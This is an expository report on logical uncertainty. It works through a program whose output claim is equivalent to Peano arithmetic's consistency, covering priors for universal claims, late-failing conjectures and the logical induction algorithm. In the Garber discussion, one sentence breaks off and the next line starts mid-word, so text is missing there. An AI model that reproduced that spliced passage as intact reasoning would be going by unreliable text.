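# Predicting the outputs of programs that cannot be proved to behave: probabilities for universal claims before proof

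## Programs whose behaviour is true but not provable

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about questions that calculation or proof could settle without new observations. For example, someone may know every line of a program but not what it will output, because running it would take too long. The theory of logical uncertainty concerns what probabilities an agent with limited time to compute should assign, and how further thinking should change them. Its roots go back to Jacob Bernoulli and George Boole, and statisticians and philosophers have worked on it more directly since about 1950.

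Most of the difficulties appear in a small example from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). A program called prg outputs only 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms from which an agent reasons do not prove that it always will. What prg computes is left unspecified. The agent can run prg on a few inputs and see that each output is 0, 1 or 2. The question is what probability it should then give to the next output being 0, 1 or 2, to each of those values separately, and to the claim that every output is 0, 1 or 2.

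The same paper illustrates what distinguishes this kind of uncertainty with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows which algorithm the computer runs may be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss determined the input. Or the observer may know the input but be unsure because the computer is calculating whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. The observer could resolve the second uncertainty by thinking for long enough, but not the first.

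### Instances and the universal claim

The agent needs axioms to reason from, and the usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA has a few rules for addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction: if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every natural number.

"For all x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2" is a universal claim, a statement that a computable property holds for every input (logicians call it a Π1 sentence). Replacing x with a particular number gives an instance, such as "prg(4) is 0, 1 or 2", which one can settle by running the program.

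Every true instance has a proof in PA. A run of the program on input 4 leaves a finite record of steps, each an elementary fact about numbers, and this record can be turned into a formal proof. The general result is the representability theorem, which says that for every computable function f there is a formula of arithmetic with which PA proves "f(n) = y" exactly when f(n) is y. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that writing down a sentence about f(3) requires only the definition of f and does not involve computing f(3). The instances of a claim about prg are therefore all short and easy to list, even when their proofs are too long to write out in practice.

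A proof of the universal claim in PA must cover every input in finitely many lines, so an infinite collection of separate proofs, one for each number, is not enough. Sometimes PA has no proof of the universal claim, even though the claim is true and PA proves each of its instances. If PA does not refute the claim either, the claim is called independent of PA.

### A program tied to the consistency of arithmetic

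This is easier to check with a specific program. The names prg and helper come from Garrabrant and colleagues, who describe helper as a second program whose outputs carry some information about those of prg, but the definitions below were written for this report as an illustration.

For an input n, starting from 1, let helper(n) be n mod 20, the remainder when 20 divides n. Let d be the digit of π in position Ack(n,n), counting from the decimal point, where Ack is the Ackermann function. Then:

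- if n encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1, prg(n) = 3;
- otherwise, if helper(n) = 17, prg(n) is 2 when d is anything from 0 to 5, 1 when d is 6 or 7, and 0 when d is 8 or 9;
- in all other cases, prg(n) = d mod 3.

The opening clause uses Kurt Gödel's method of encoding texts as numbers. A fixed code turns any text into a number, so any number can be decoded and read as a text, usually gibberish. To check whether n encodes a proof of 0 = 1, a program decodes n, confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and checks whether the last line is "0 = 1". These steps are mechanical and always finish.

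The Ackermann function makes the outputs hard to compute. Three rules define it: Ack(0,n) = n + 1; Ack(m+1,0) = Ack(m,1); and Ack(m+1,n+1) = Ack(m, Ack(m+1,n)). On equal arguments it starts small, with Ack(1,1) = 3, Ack(2,2) = 7 and Ack(3,3) = 61. The digits of π in those positions are 1, 6 and 5, so prg outputs 1, then 0, then 2. But Ack(4,4) is 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3, and no known method could find the digit in that position on any computer that could exist. The digit still has a definite value, and PA proves what it is.

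The value of helper(n) partly predicts the program's output. When helper(n) is 17, six of the ten possible digits lead to an output of 2. On other inputs, only three do (2, 5 and 8). An agent that cannot compute the digit can still compute helper(n) quickly.

The universal claim that prg outputs only 0, 1 or 2 is equivalent to the consistency of PA. If the claim is true, the clause that outputs 3 never applies, so no number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1, and PA is consistent. Conversely, if PA is consistent, that clause never applies, and the other two can only output 0, 1 or 2 because d is a digit. PA can prove this equivalence, so a PA proof of the universal claim would give a PA proof that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove its own consistency. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove the universal claim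 about prg.

Showing that PA can neither prove nor disprove the universal claim requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. Even if PA is consistent, it could still wrongly prove "PA is inconsistent", and with it the negation of the universal claim. Everything below assumes that PA proves no false statements about which computations halt, which rules this out. Practically every mathematician accepts the stronger claim that all of PA's theorems are true of the natural numbers.

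PA proves that every instance of the claim has a proof in PA. For any n, there are two cases. If n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, the instance is true, and a run of the program supplies its proof. If n does encode one, PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, including this instance. Yet PA does not prove that every instance is true, because passing from provable to true in every case would require PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove.

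### Arithmetic with extra numbers

Logicians also describe independence through models. A model of PA is any collection of objects, with its own addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model. A sentence of arithmetic is true, without qualification, when it holds in the standard model.

PA has other models too. We can show this by adding a new name c to the language, along with the endless list of axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on. Any finite part of the list is consistent with PA, since c could be a large ordinary number. A proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of the new axioms. PA with the whole list is therefore consistent, and by a different theorem of Gödel's, the completeness theorem, every consistent set of axioms has a model. In this model, c stands for an object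 larger than every ordinary number. The model also contains c + 1, c − 1, c + c and many other such objects, with no smallest or largest among them. Models with these extra numbers are called nonstandard, and nothing PA can prove distinguishes the extra numbers from the ordinary ones.

The completeness theorem also implies that PA proves every sentence that holds in all its models. PA does not prove the universal claim about prg, so the claim fails in some model, where prg(x) = 3 for some x. This x must be one of the extra numbers, because PA proves the claim for each ordinary number and whatever PA proves holds in all its models. Within the model, x meets every condition in PA's definition of "encodes a proof of 0 = 1". Decoded from outside the model, x gives a sequence with infinitely many lines, so it is not an actual proof, which must be finite.

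A person who runs prg on ordinary inputs will never encounter a counterexample of this sort. It still matters for probabilities, because an agent that reasons only from PA cannot rule out the models that contain one.

### Logical omniscience

The standard rules of probability carry over to sentences fairly easily. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives three conditions: a trivial truth gets probability 1, equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". An assignment that meets these conditions and gives the axioms of PA probability 1 is coherent over PA. It therefore gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0.

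A probability assignment is coherent over PA exactly when it comes from a probability distribution over models of PA, with the probability of each sentence being the chance that it holds in a randomly drawn model. Yuan credits this equivalence to the logician Haim Gaifman.

For prg, the instance "prg(4) is 0, 1 or 2" holds in every model, so it gets probability 1, as does every other instance. "prg(4) = 2" holds in every model or in none, so its probability is 1 or 0, depending on a digit of π that nobody will ever compute. The universal claim holds in some models and fails in others, so any probability from 0 to 1 is coherent. If the agent comes to accept that PA is consistent, conditioning on this removes from the lottery every model in which prg outputs 3 somewhere, and the claim's probability becomes 1. Gaifman also proposed a stricter rule that ties the probability of a universal claim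 to the probabilities of its instances, but coherence alone does not require it.

Coherence completely fixes the probabilities that are hardest to work out but leaves open the one that no computation could settle, which is a strange result for an agent that wants to predict a program. Coherence requires logical omniscience, which means the agent must already be certain of everything that follows from its axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this problem to the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

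The usual defence of coherence rests on betting, and it makes matters worse. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that an agent with incoherent probabilities will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/3 to each possible value of prg(4). For each value, it will pay a third of a dollar for a ticket worth a dollar if that value is correct. Two of the three tickets are worthless in every possible state of the world. By the betting standard the agent is irrational for offering to buy them, although its only failure is not computing a digit too distant to compute. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent just by knowing some logical fact that the agent does not.

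### Early replies

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, was among the first to see the problem.

Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, treats an agent's beliefs as a collection of comparisons of the form "this is more likely than that", and calls the collection reasonable if no contradiction can be derived from it. His working rule is to assume that a body of beliefs is reasonable until someone derives a contradiction from it. Under that rule, the agent who assigns probability 1/3 to each value of prg(4) counts as reasonable until somebody derives the digit. The rule does not help the agent choose between 1/3 and some other number.

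In 1967, Ian Hacking made the dependence on time explicit by proposing that an agent need not respect an implication between two sentences until it has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this proposal as close in spirit to their own approach but unsatisfactory, because it leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof arrives. For prg(4) the proof never arrives in practice, so Hacking's rule leaves the probabilities open indefinitely.

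Philosophers of science met the same problem when studying how evidence supports theories. Clark Glymour had pointed out that scientists often support a new theory with facts they already knew, as Einstein did in 1915 with the drift in Mercury's orbit. A Bayesian agent already gives a known fact probability 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), replied that the scientist becomes more confident by discovering that the theory entails the fact. A logically omniscient agent can never make such a discovery. Garber also found it absurd to count a person as irrational for not knowing the least prime above one million, but not for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

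He compared two ways of letting an agent learn logic. It could condition on the newly proved entailment in the ordinary way, but that has no effect if the entailment had probability 1 all along. Or it could set the relevant probability to 1 on finding the proof and then restore coherence as best it can, so that coherence becomes a goal and stops being a requirement at every moment. Garber objected that this second policy gives very little guidance, since an agent can follow it and raise or lower its confidence in the theory as it likes. His own solution enters "the theory entails the fact" into the language as a new, unanalysed sentence, which can have a probability below 1 without any breach of coherence. Eells complained that such an agent is certain of one logical truth and unsure of another with exactly the same form. The objection seems right to me

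asure the proposal by logical form. An agent that predicts prg has to use the structure of its sentences, for instance the fact that prg(4) cannot be both 0 and 1, and an unanalysed sentence has no structure to use.

A later proposal keeps coherence as the ideal and measures how far an agent falls short of it. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) take up the statistician L. J. Savage's challenge to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. They suggest using their earlier measure, the rate of incoherence, which is roughly the sure loss a bookmaker can force on an agent relative to the size of the bets. Uncertainty about mathematics then counts as a kind of incoherence, and its degree varies between agents. An agent that gives probability 1 to both "prg(4) = 0" and "prg(4) = 1" will lose money to anyone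 who knows that a program has a single output, while one that gives 1/3 to each value will lose for certain only to someone who knows the digit.

Logical inductors are based on that difference in what the bookmaker must know. Garrabrant and colleagues define them as sequences of probabilities against which no bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited gains.

### Range, value and the claim about all inputs

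An agent that faces prg has three questions to answer, and they differ in what PA can do for them.

The question of range is whether the next output will be 0, 1 or 2. For every n, PA proves that the answer is "yes", and these theorems differ only in the number they contain.

For every n, PA proves one of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" and refutes the other two. The useful question is which one it proves. This changes from input to input with the digits of π, and the only visible pattern is a loose one that comes from helper.

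The universal claim is that the output is 0, 1 or 2 on every input. PA neither proves nor refutes it, and running the program longer cannot change that.

Each sentence about range or value that the agent is unsure of has a proof or a refutation, even if it is too long for anyone to write out. The universal claim has no proof of any length. The agent can't always tell these two cases apart. It can list the theorems of PA one after another, and any provable sentence will eventually appear, but no algorithm can identify in general the sentences that never will. If a sentence has not appeared after a million days, it may be independent of PA, or its proof may turn up the next day.

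Whether a program's behaviour can be proved also depends on the axioms. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that PA is consistent, and so proves that prg outputs only 0, 1 or 2. But ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove the same of a program that outputs 3 when its input encodes a ZFC proof of 0 = 1. For any stronger consistent system whose axioms a computer can list, there is a similar program whose behaviour that system cannot prove.

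## What checked outputs say about all outputs

Suppose an agent knows nothing about prg except how to run it. It can feed the program inputs and count how often the output is 0, 1 or 2. Treating the program as a black box ignores the information in its source code, but statisticians have studied the resulting question since the eighteenth century.

In the simplest case, the agent draws its inputs at random, using any method that gives every natural number a positive chance. For example, it can toss a coin until heads comes up and use the number of tosses. The chances cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal chances cannot add up to 1. Let r be the chance that a random input leads to an output of 0, 1 or 2. The universal claim is true exactly when r = 1.

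### The rule of succession

If each independent draw succeeds with probability r, then n draws all succeed with probability r^n. The agent does not know r, so it needs a prior, which is a distribution of belief over the possible values of r before any test. In 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, the chance of n successes in a row is the integral of r^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n+1).

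Given n successes, the chance that the next draw also succeeds is the chance of n + 1 successes in a row divided by the chance of n in a row:

(1/(n+2)) ÷ (1/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+2)

This is the rule of succession. The same division gives the chance that the next N draws all succeed:

(1/(n+N+1)) ÷ (1/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+N+1)

After 100 successes, the agent gives the next output a probability of 101/102, or about 0.99, of fitting the pattern. The probability that the next 100 outputs all fit is about 1/2, and for the next 10,000 it is about 1/100. As the number of future outputs grows, this probability goes to 0. However many tests the program has passed, the agent remains certain that a bad output would turn up if it kept drawing long enough.

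That certainty comes from the prior, and no run of successes can remove it. A uniform prior spreads belief over a continuum, so the single value r = 1 has probability 0. Conditioning on a test result multiplies that probability by some factor, so it stays 0.

### A prior probability for the universal claim

The philosopher C. D. Broad noticed the problem in 1918. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys responded to it in papers of 1919 and 1921. They argued that since scientists become confident in exact general laws after a finite number of observations, they must, if they reason by probability, have given those laws a probability above zero at the start. Wrinch and Jeffreys suggested ranking possible laws by simplicity and giving them probabilities that shrink fast enough down the list to have a finite sum.

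Rudolf Carnap accepted that a universal law gets probability zero. He studied a family of rules with a parameter λ that sets how slowly an agent learns from experience. When each output either fits or fails to fit, the probability that the next one fits, after n that did, is (n + λ/2)/(n + λ). Setting λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. For any λ above 0, the chance that the next output fails shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite limit, so a failure somewhere has probability 1. Carnap argued that nobody needs the universal law. An engineer who builds a bridge relies on the law for that bridge and perhaps the next few, and the probability that it holds for those can be very high.

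That reply works for someone who only wants to predict prg's next output, but it sets aside the claim about all inputs, which is either true or false.

In 1966 Jaakko Hintikka repaired Carnap's system by first spreading the prior over which kinds of things occur at all. Suppose an agent observing prg expects outputs from 0 to 3. The program might use any of 15 non-empty sets of outputs, and the universal claim is true for the seven that leave out 3. The agent gives each set some probability and learns frequencies within it in Carnap's way. Once 0, 1 and 2 have all appeared, but not 3, only {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 2, 3} remain possible. If these two started out equally probable, and the agent uses uniform priors within each, the probability of {0, 1, 2} after n outputs is (n+3)/(n+6), which is 0.97 after 100. The larger set becomes less probable because it implies some chance of a 3 at every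 step, and none has appeared.

A version with only two hypotheses shows how fast this works. Let the agent give the universal claim a prior of 0.1, and spread the other 0.9 uniformly over the possible values of r. If the claim is true, n tests succeed with probability 1. Otherwise they succeed with probability 1/(n+1), as before. Bayes's theorem gives the claim a probability of

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/(n+1))

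after n successes.

| Outputs checked | Next one fits (uniform prior) | Next 10,000 all fit (uniform prior) | Universal claim (prior of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.001 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.918 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.991 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.500 | 0.999 |

The choice of 0.1 matters less than one might fear. An agent that starts from 0.01 still reaches 0.990 after 10,000 tests.

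Much more depends on what the agent expects if the claim is false. A uniform prior over r makes most faulty programs fail often, so a long run of successes counts heavily against them. Suppose instead that a faulty program would fail on one input in a million. It would then pass 10,000 random tests 99% of the time, and the agent's probability for the universal claim would creep from 0.1 to 0.101. The numbers in the table are only as good as the assumption that a fault, if there is one, would probably have shown itself by now. (Logical inductors also end up giving such claims a probability above zero, by a different route.)

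### Are small numbers a fair sample?

People who test a claim about numbers rarely draw inputs at random. They start with the smallest numbers and work up until they run out of time. Gottlob Frege objected to this kind of induction in 1884, arguing that a number's position in the series affects its properties. Places do not differ in this way, so a physicist can expect an experiment to give the same result in another room.

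Baker (2024), in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, restates his 2007 argument, which builds on Frege's remark. Every number that anyone can check is small enough to write in ordinary decimal notation, with exponents but without exponents of exponents. Infinitely many numbers are too large for that, and nobody will ever check them. A number's size is also known to affect its properties. Primes and squares become rarer as numbers grow, and no number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors, while plenty of larger numbers do. The checked cases are therefore a biased and vanishingly small sample, and Baker concluded in 2007 that they give a universal claim no support.

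Some critics replied that every scientific sample is biased in the same way, because all observations come from our own neighbourhood in space and time. Baker convincingly answers that nothing suggests physical laws change with distance from human observers, whereas many properties of numbers change with size.

His examples are easier to challenge. To show that checkable numbers are misleading, he needed a claim that is true of every checkable number but fails later. His one candidate compared the count of primes with an estimate of it, and a better bound later showed that the first failure occurs well within the range of numbers people can write down.

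Probability theory also limits where an agent can place its doubts. Suppose it gives a universal claim a probability of 0.1 and goes through the inputs in order. The claim cannot be more probable than any finite run of its instances. If the agent saw at least a 10% chance of failure at each of 22 inputs, given that everything earlier had passed, the chance of all 22 passing would be at most 0.9^22, which is less than 0.1. So at most 21 inputs can have a 10% or higher chance of failure, and by the same calculation at most 229 can have a chance of 1% or more. Someone who thinks each input is riskier than the one before has to give the claim probability 0. A more moderate sceptic can believe that any failure lies beyond the inputs anyone has checked, but has to place most of the probability of failure in some finite stretch.

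Baker still thinks that small numbers are a biased sample, but he now argues that the bias makes them a harder test. If 1,000 professional athletes all fall short of a proposed limit on human strength, that is better evidence for the limit than if 1,000 people picked at random do. In his view, the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are like the athletes. They include primes, squares, perfect numbers and Fibonacci numbers in a variety that no later stretch of the same length can match. They include most of the boundary cases, such as 2, the only even prime, which has to be left out of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. They also include rare combinations, such as 144, the only number above 1 that is both square and Fibonacci.

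This fits mathematicians' practice of starting with the smallest cases even when a random selection of larger ones would be easy to compute, which would be odd if they thought small cases were uninformative. But Baker allows for exceptions. Only three perfect numbers lie below 1,000, so checking that far gives little evidence about whether all perfect numbers are even. Some claims are also more likely to fail for larger numbers. For example, the claim that no number is a sum of two positive cubes in three different ways first fails at 87,539,319.

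The claim about prg is an exception of this last kind. The program outputs 3 only if its input encodes a proof of 0 = 1, and under any ordinary code a small number decodes to a text too short to be such a proof. An agent that has read the source code knows that prg would pass its first 10,000 tests whether or not PA is consistent, so the tests don't change its probability for the universal claim. An agent that treats prg as a black box would raise that probability from 0.1 to 0.999 on the same evidence.

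Whether small cases are easy or hard depends on what would make a claim fail. For some conjectures, mathematicians can estimate how many counterexamples to expect beyond the checked range.

### Patterns that broke late

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). He had checked this for n up to 1,500.

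Baker recounts that there was also an argument for the conjecture. Every prime has an odd number of prime factors (one), and composite numbers seem equally likely to have an odd or even number, so odd counts should stay ahead. But the conjecture implied certain exact relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, and few mathematicians expected such relations to hold. In 1958 C. B. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture without finding a specific counterexample. R. S. Lehman found one two years later, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257.

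An agent that gave the conjecture a prior of 0.1 and used the calculation in the table would have reached 0.994 after Pólya's 1,500 cases. If it had continued through 906,150,256, its remaining doubt would have been about one in a hundred million, but the conjecture fails at the next number. The main mistake is treating the cases as independent tests. Each case depends on a running total that differs by one from the previous total, so once odd counts are well ahead, a long run of further successes is guaranteed.

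The Mertens conjecture, from the late nineteenth century, also concerns a running total. The total skips every number with a repeated prime factor. For each of the others, it adds 1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture was that for every n above 1, the total up to n stays between −√n and √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it indirectly in 1985, without producing a specific counterexample. Greg Hurst later computed the total up to 10^16, and the bound held throughout that range.

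Baker had relied on a comparison between the number of primes up to x and an estimate of that number called the logarithmic integral. The estimate was too high in every case anyone had computed, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. In 1933, Stanley Skewes gave the first bound on where this must happen, 10^(10^(10^34)), assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Baker cites a 2010 result that lowers the bound to a little over 10^316.

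The reason for this delay is well understood. The gap between the estimate and the true count fluctuates, and the fluctuations that Littlewood could guarantee grow, relative to the estimate's usual excess, like the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of x. At 10^316 that triple logarithm is still less than 2. Checking a billion times as many cases would barely increase it, so the larger check would test the claim under nearly the same conditions.

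Checking still has value despite late failures like these. They are famous partly because they are unusual, and in each of them there was some theoretical reason to suspect that small cases might be easy.

### Pólya on plausible reasoning

Pólya later wrote the best-known account of how mathematicians judge claims they cannot yet prove, *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). His basic pattern is that if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. A gains only a little credibility if B closely resembles consequences of A that have already been verified, but a lot if B is very different from them or was very improbable in itself.

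All of this follows from a rule of probability. When A implies B, the probability of A given B is the prior probability of A divided by the prior probability of B. Learning that B is true therefore raises the probability of A by a larger factor when B was less probable.

After the first 100 random tests, the agent in the table already gives the next one a 99.9% chance of succeeding, so a success multiplies the probability of the universal claim by only 1.0008. An agent that knows prg's source code can choose better tests, namely numbers that decode to long texts in which most lines follow correctly from earlier ones and the last line is "0 = 1". If PA is inconsistent, a genuine proof of "0 = 1" will closely resemble some of these texts.

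Pólya used his patterns to judge whether a claim had become more or less credible, but declined to put a number on the change. Corfield (2001) acknowledges in *Bayesianism in Mathematics* that everything in a Bayesian treatment rests on the priors and that how an expert would arrive at them is enormously complicated, which gives some support to Pólya's caution. Mathematicians still have to judge credibility. Gowers (2023), himself a mathematician, calls such judgements a fundamental part of research, because a proof can take a long time and it helps to know beforehand which statements are likely to be true.

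A 2026 result on the Riemann hypothesis is a good example of Pólya's pattern. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. In October an OpenAI model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes this as the first result to clear zeros from any strip of fixed width. The Riemann hypothesis implies this result, so the proof should have made the hypothesis more credible. But the gain was small for anyone who already believed the hypothesis. A mathematician who gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and the weaker statement 0.92 would have raised the 0.9 to 0.978 after the proof.

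### How old conjectures turned out in 2026

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis had long been a standard example of a well-supported universal claim. It is equivalent to the claim that a certain inequality holds for every n, and a computer can check the inequality for any given n. David Platt and Timothy Trudgian had confirmed in 2021 that about the first 12 trillion zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and the proof shows that the rest do too.

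Other long-standing beliefs turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take time proportional to n², and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm has an exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network requires an exponent of 3. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

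The main evidence for these hypotheses had been decades of failure to find better algorithms, which is also an induction from a limited sample, the algorithms people had thought of. Like a late counterexample, the improvement becomes noticeable only at very large n. Ignoring constant factors, n^1.9992 is half of n² only when n reaches 2^1,250, or about 10^376, so nobody could have noticed the improvement by timing programs.

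In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts discussed in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The conjecture held that the number of steps needed to walk along the edges of a many-dimensional polyhedron from one corner to another never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. It replaced a more exact conjecture from 1957, which Francisco Santos refuted in 2010 with an example in 43 dimensions.

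Enough open problems were resolved in 2026 that we can count how often the result was a counterexample. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report that 78 of 372 results (21%) in the papers OpenAI released in October were counterexamples. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) raises the question of whether AI systems are especially good at finding counterexamples, and points out that they also find difficult proofs. djbinder's comparison gives no sign that they are especially good at counterexamples.

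One in five should not be taken as the chance that any universal claim is false, because open problems are an unusual selection of claims. A claim that fails at n = 12 is refuted too early to become a famous conjecture, and one with an easy proof soon becomes a theorem. A claim about the outputs of an arbitrary program has not been filtered in this way.

The settled problems are a further selection from that list. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372. Even if all 4,000 had been universal claims, with 78 refuted, the share that was false could be anywhere from 2% to more than 90%, depending on how many of the unsettled claims were false.

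Many famous conjectures are also not universal claims of the kind made about prg, which one run on a bad input would refute. No single polyhedron could refute the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, because a polynomial bound with a larger power might still hold for it. Refuting the 3SUM hypothesis required an algorithm and a proof that it is correct and fast on every input, which no finite number of runs could show.

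The record is also lopsided because a long enough search would refute any false universal claim, while a true one that is independent of the axioms in use can stay open forever. The claim about prg, for example, is independent of PA.

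## Learning that each new output will fit

An agent that knows prg's code but has no time to run it could wait for proofs. It would start by giving every sentence probability 0, work through all possible PA proofs in order of length, and raise a sentence's probability to 1 when it found a proof. In the limit, it would be certain of exactly the theorems. But it would have no expectations about outputs it had not yet computed, even after a million earlier ones had all been 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that such an agent is easy to define. The difficulty is in recognising a pattern well before finding the proofs.

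The approach is to treat the agent's probabilities as prices and ask whether anyone could keep making money by trading at them. If the agent kept underpricing bets on prg's outputs, a bettor who had noticed the pattern could profit repeatedly. So an agent that no such bettor can exploit must have learned the pattern too.

### Proofs, prices and traders

The deductive process gives the agent a finite set of proved sentences each day, and each set includes all the earlier ones. In the standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Other orders are allowed, as long as a program can produce them and every theorem eventually appears.

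Each day the agent writes down a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A price of 0.8 for "prg(4) is 0, 1 or 2" means that the agent will buy or sell, for 80 cents, a share worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues picture these prices in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Recording the prices separates what the agent already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count when the sum has sixteen ones.

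A trader is a betting strategy. On day n it places an order, which lists some sentences and the number of shares of each to buy or sell. These numbers can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, through formulas built from addition, multiplication, maxima and a restricted form of division. Only efficient traders count, meaning those that write down the order for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This allows more steps each day, but usually far too few to run prg(n).

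A trader does not need to interpret the sentences it trades. For example, one simple trader compares the prices of a sentence and its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. It profits whenever the agent has not recognized that the two are equivalent.

Orders must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in prices can only cause a tiny change in the order. This is needed because the agent sets its prices by looking at the orders, which themselves depend on the prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader should buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make money at every price. A continuous trader can only go from buying to selling gradually, so there is some price at which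 it does not trade at all.

Requiring continuity restricts traders little, because they can replace an abrupt cutoff with a steep slope. Instead of buying one share whenever the price is at most 80 cents, a trader can buy a full share at 80 cents or below, none at 90 cents or above, and a fraction that falls linearly from one to zero in between.

### What counts as exploiting the agent

To tell whether a trader is making money, we need to value its shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues value them using worlds. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day n if every sentence proved by day n is true in that world.

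A plausible world may still be impossible. For example, before the deductive process has revealed anything about prg(4), some plausible worlds make both "prg(4) = 0" and "prg(4) = 1" true, because nothing in the form of the two sentences prevents it. The process eliminates those worlds once it proves that the program has only one output on each input.

In each plausible world, a trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares. The trader exploits the agent if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

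Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 100, the trader has spent $50 by then, and its apparent loss can never exceed that amount. From that day on, its gains grow by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA will never prove or refute. Suppose the agent prices the universal claim about prg at 20 cents and its negation at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth $10. If the agent kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase every day.

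An agent satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits its prices. Yuan describes the criterion as a weak version of the ban on Dutch books. It only prevents an efficient strategy from taking more and more money at limited risk, so a bookmaker who happens to know a distant digit of π can still take a dollar from the agent.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

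Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy the criterion for any deductive process. They begin with an easier task, protecting the agent from a single trader.

Suppose this trader deals in only one sentence. The agent can inspect the trader's formula before choosing a price. If the trader would buy at 0 and sell at a dollar, the agent chooses a price in between at which it does neither, which must exist because the formula is continuous. If the trader would buy even at a dollar, the agent charges a dollar, the most a share can be worth. If it would sell even at 0, the agent sets the price at 0, and the trader receives nothing for its shares. In all three cases, the trader cannot profit in any world.

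With several sentences, the trader's demand for one can depend on the prices of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader wants to buy, or lowers it by the number the trader wants to sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. The rule is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0.

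These exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, the trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which sums to one dollar.

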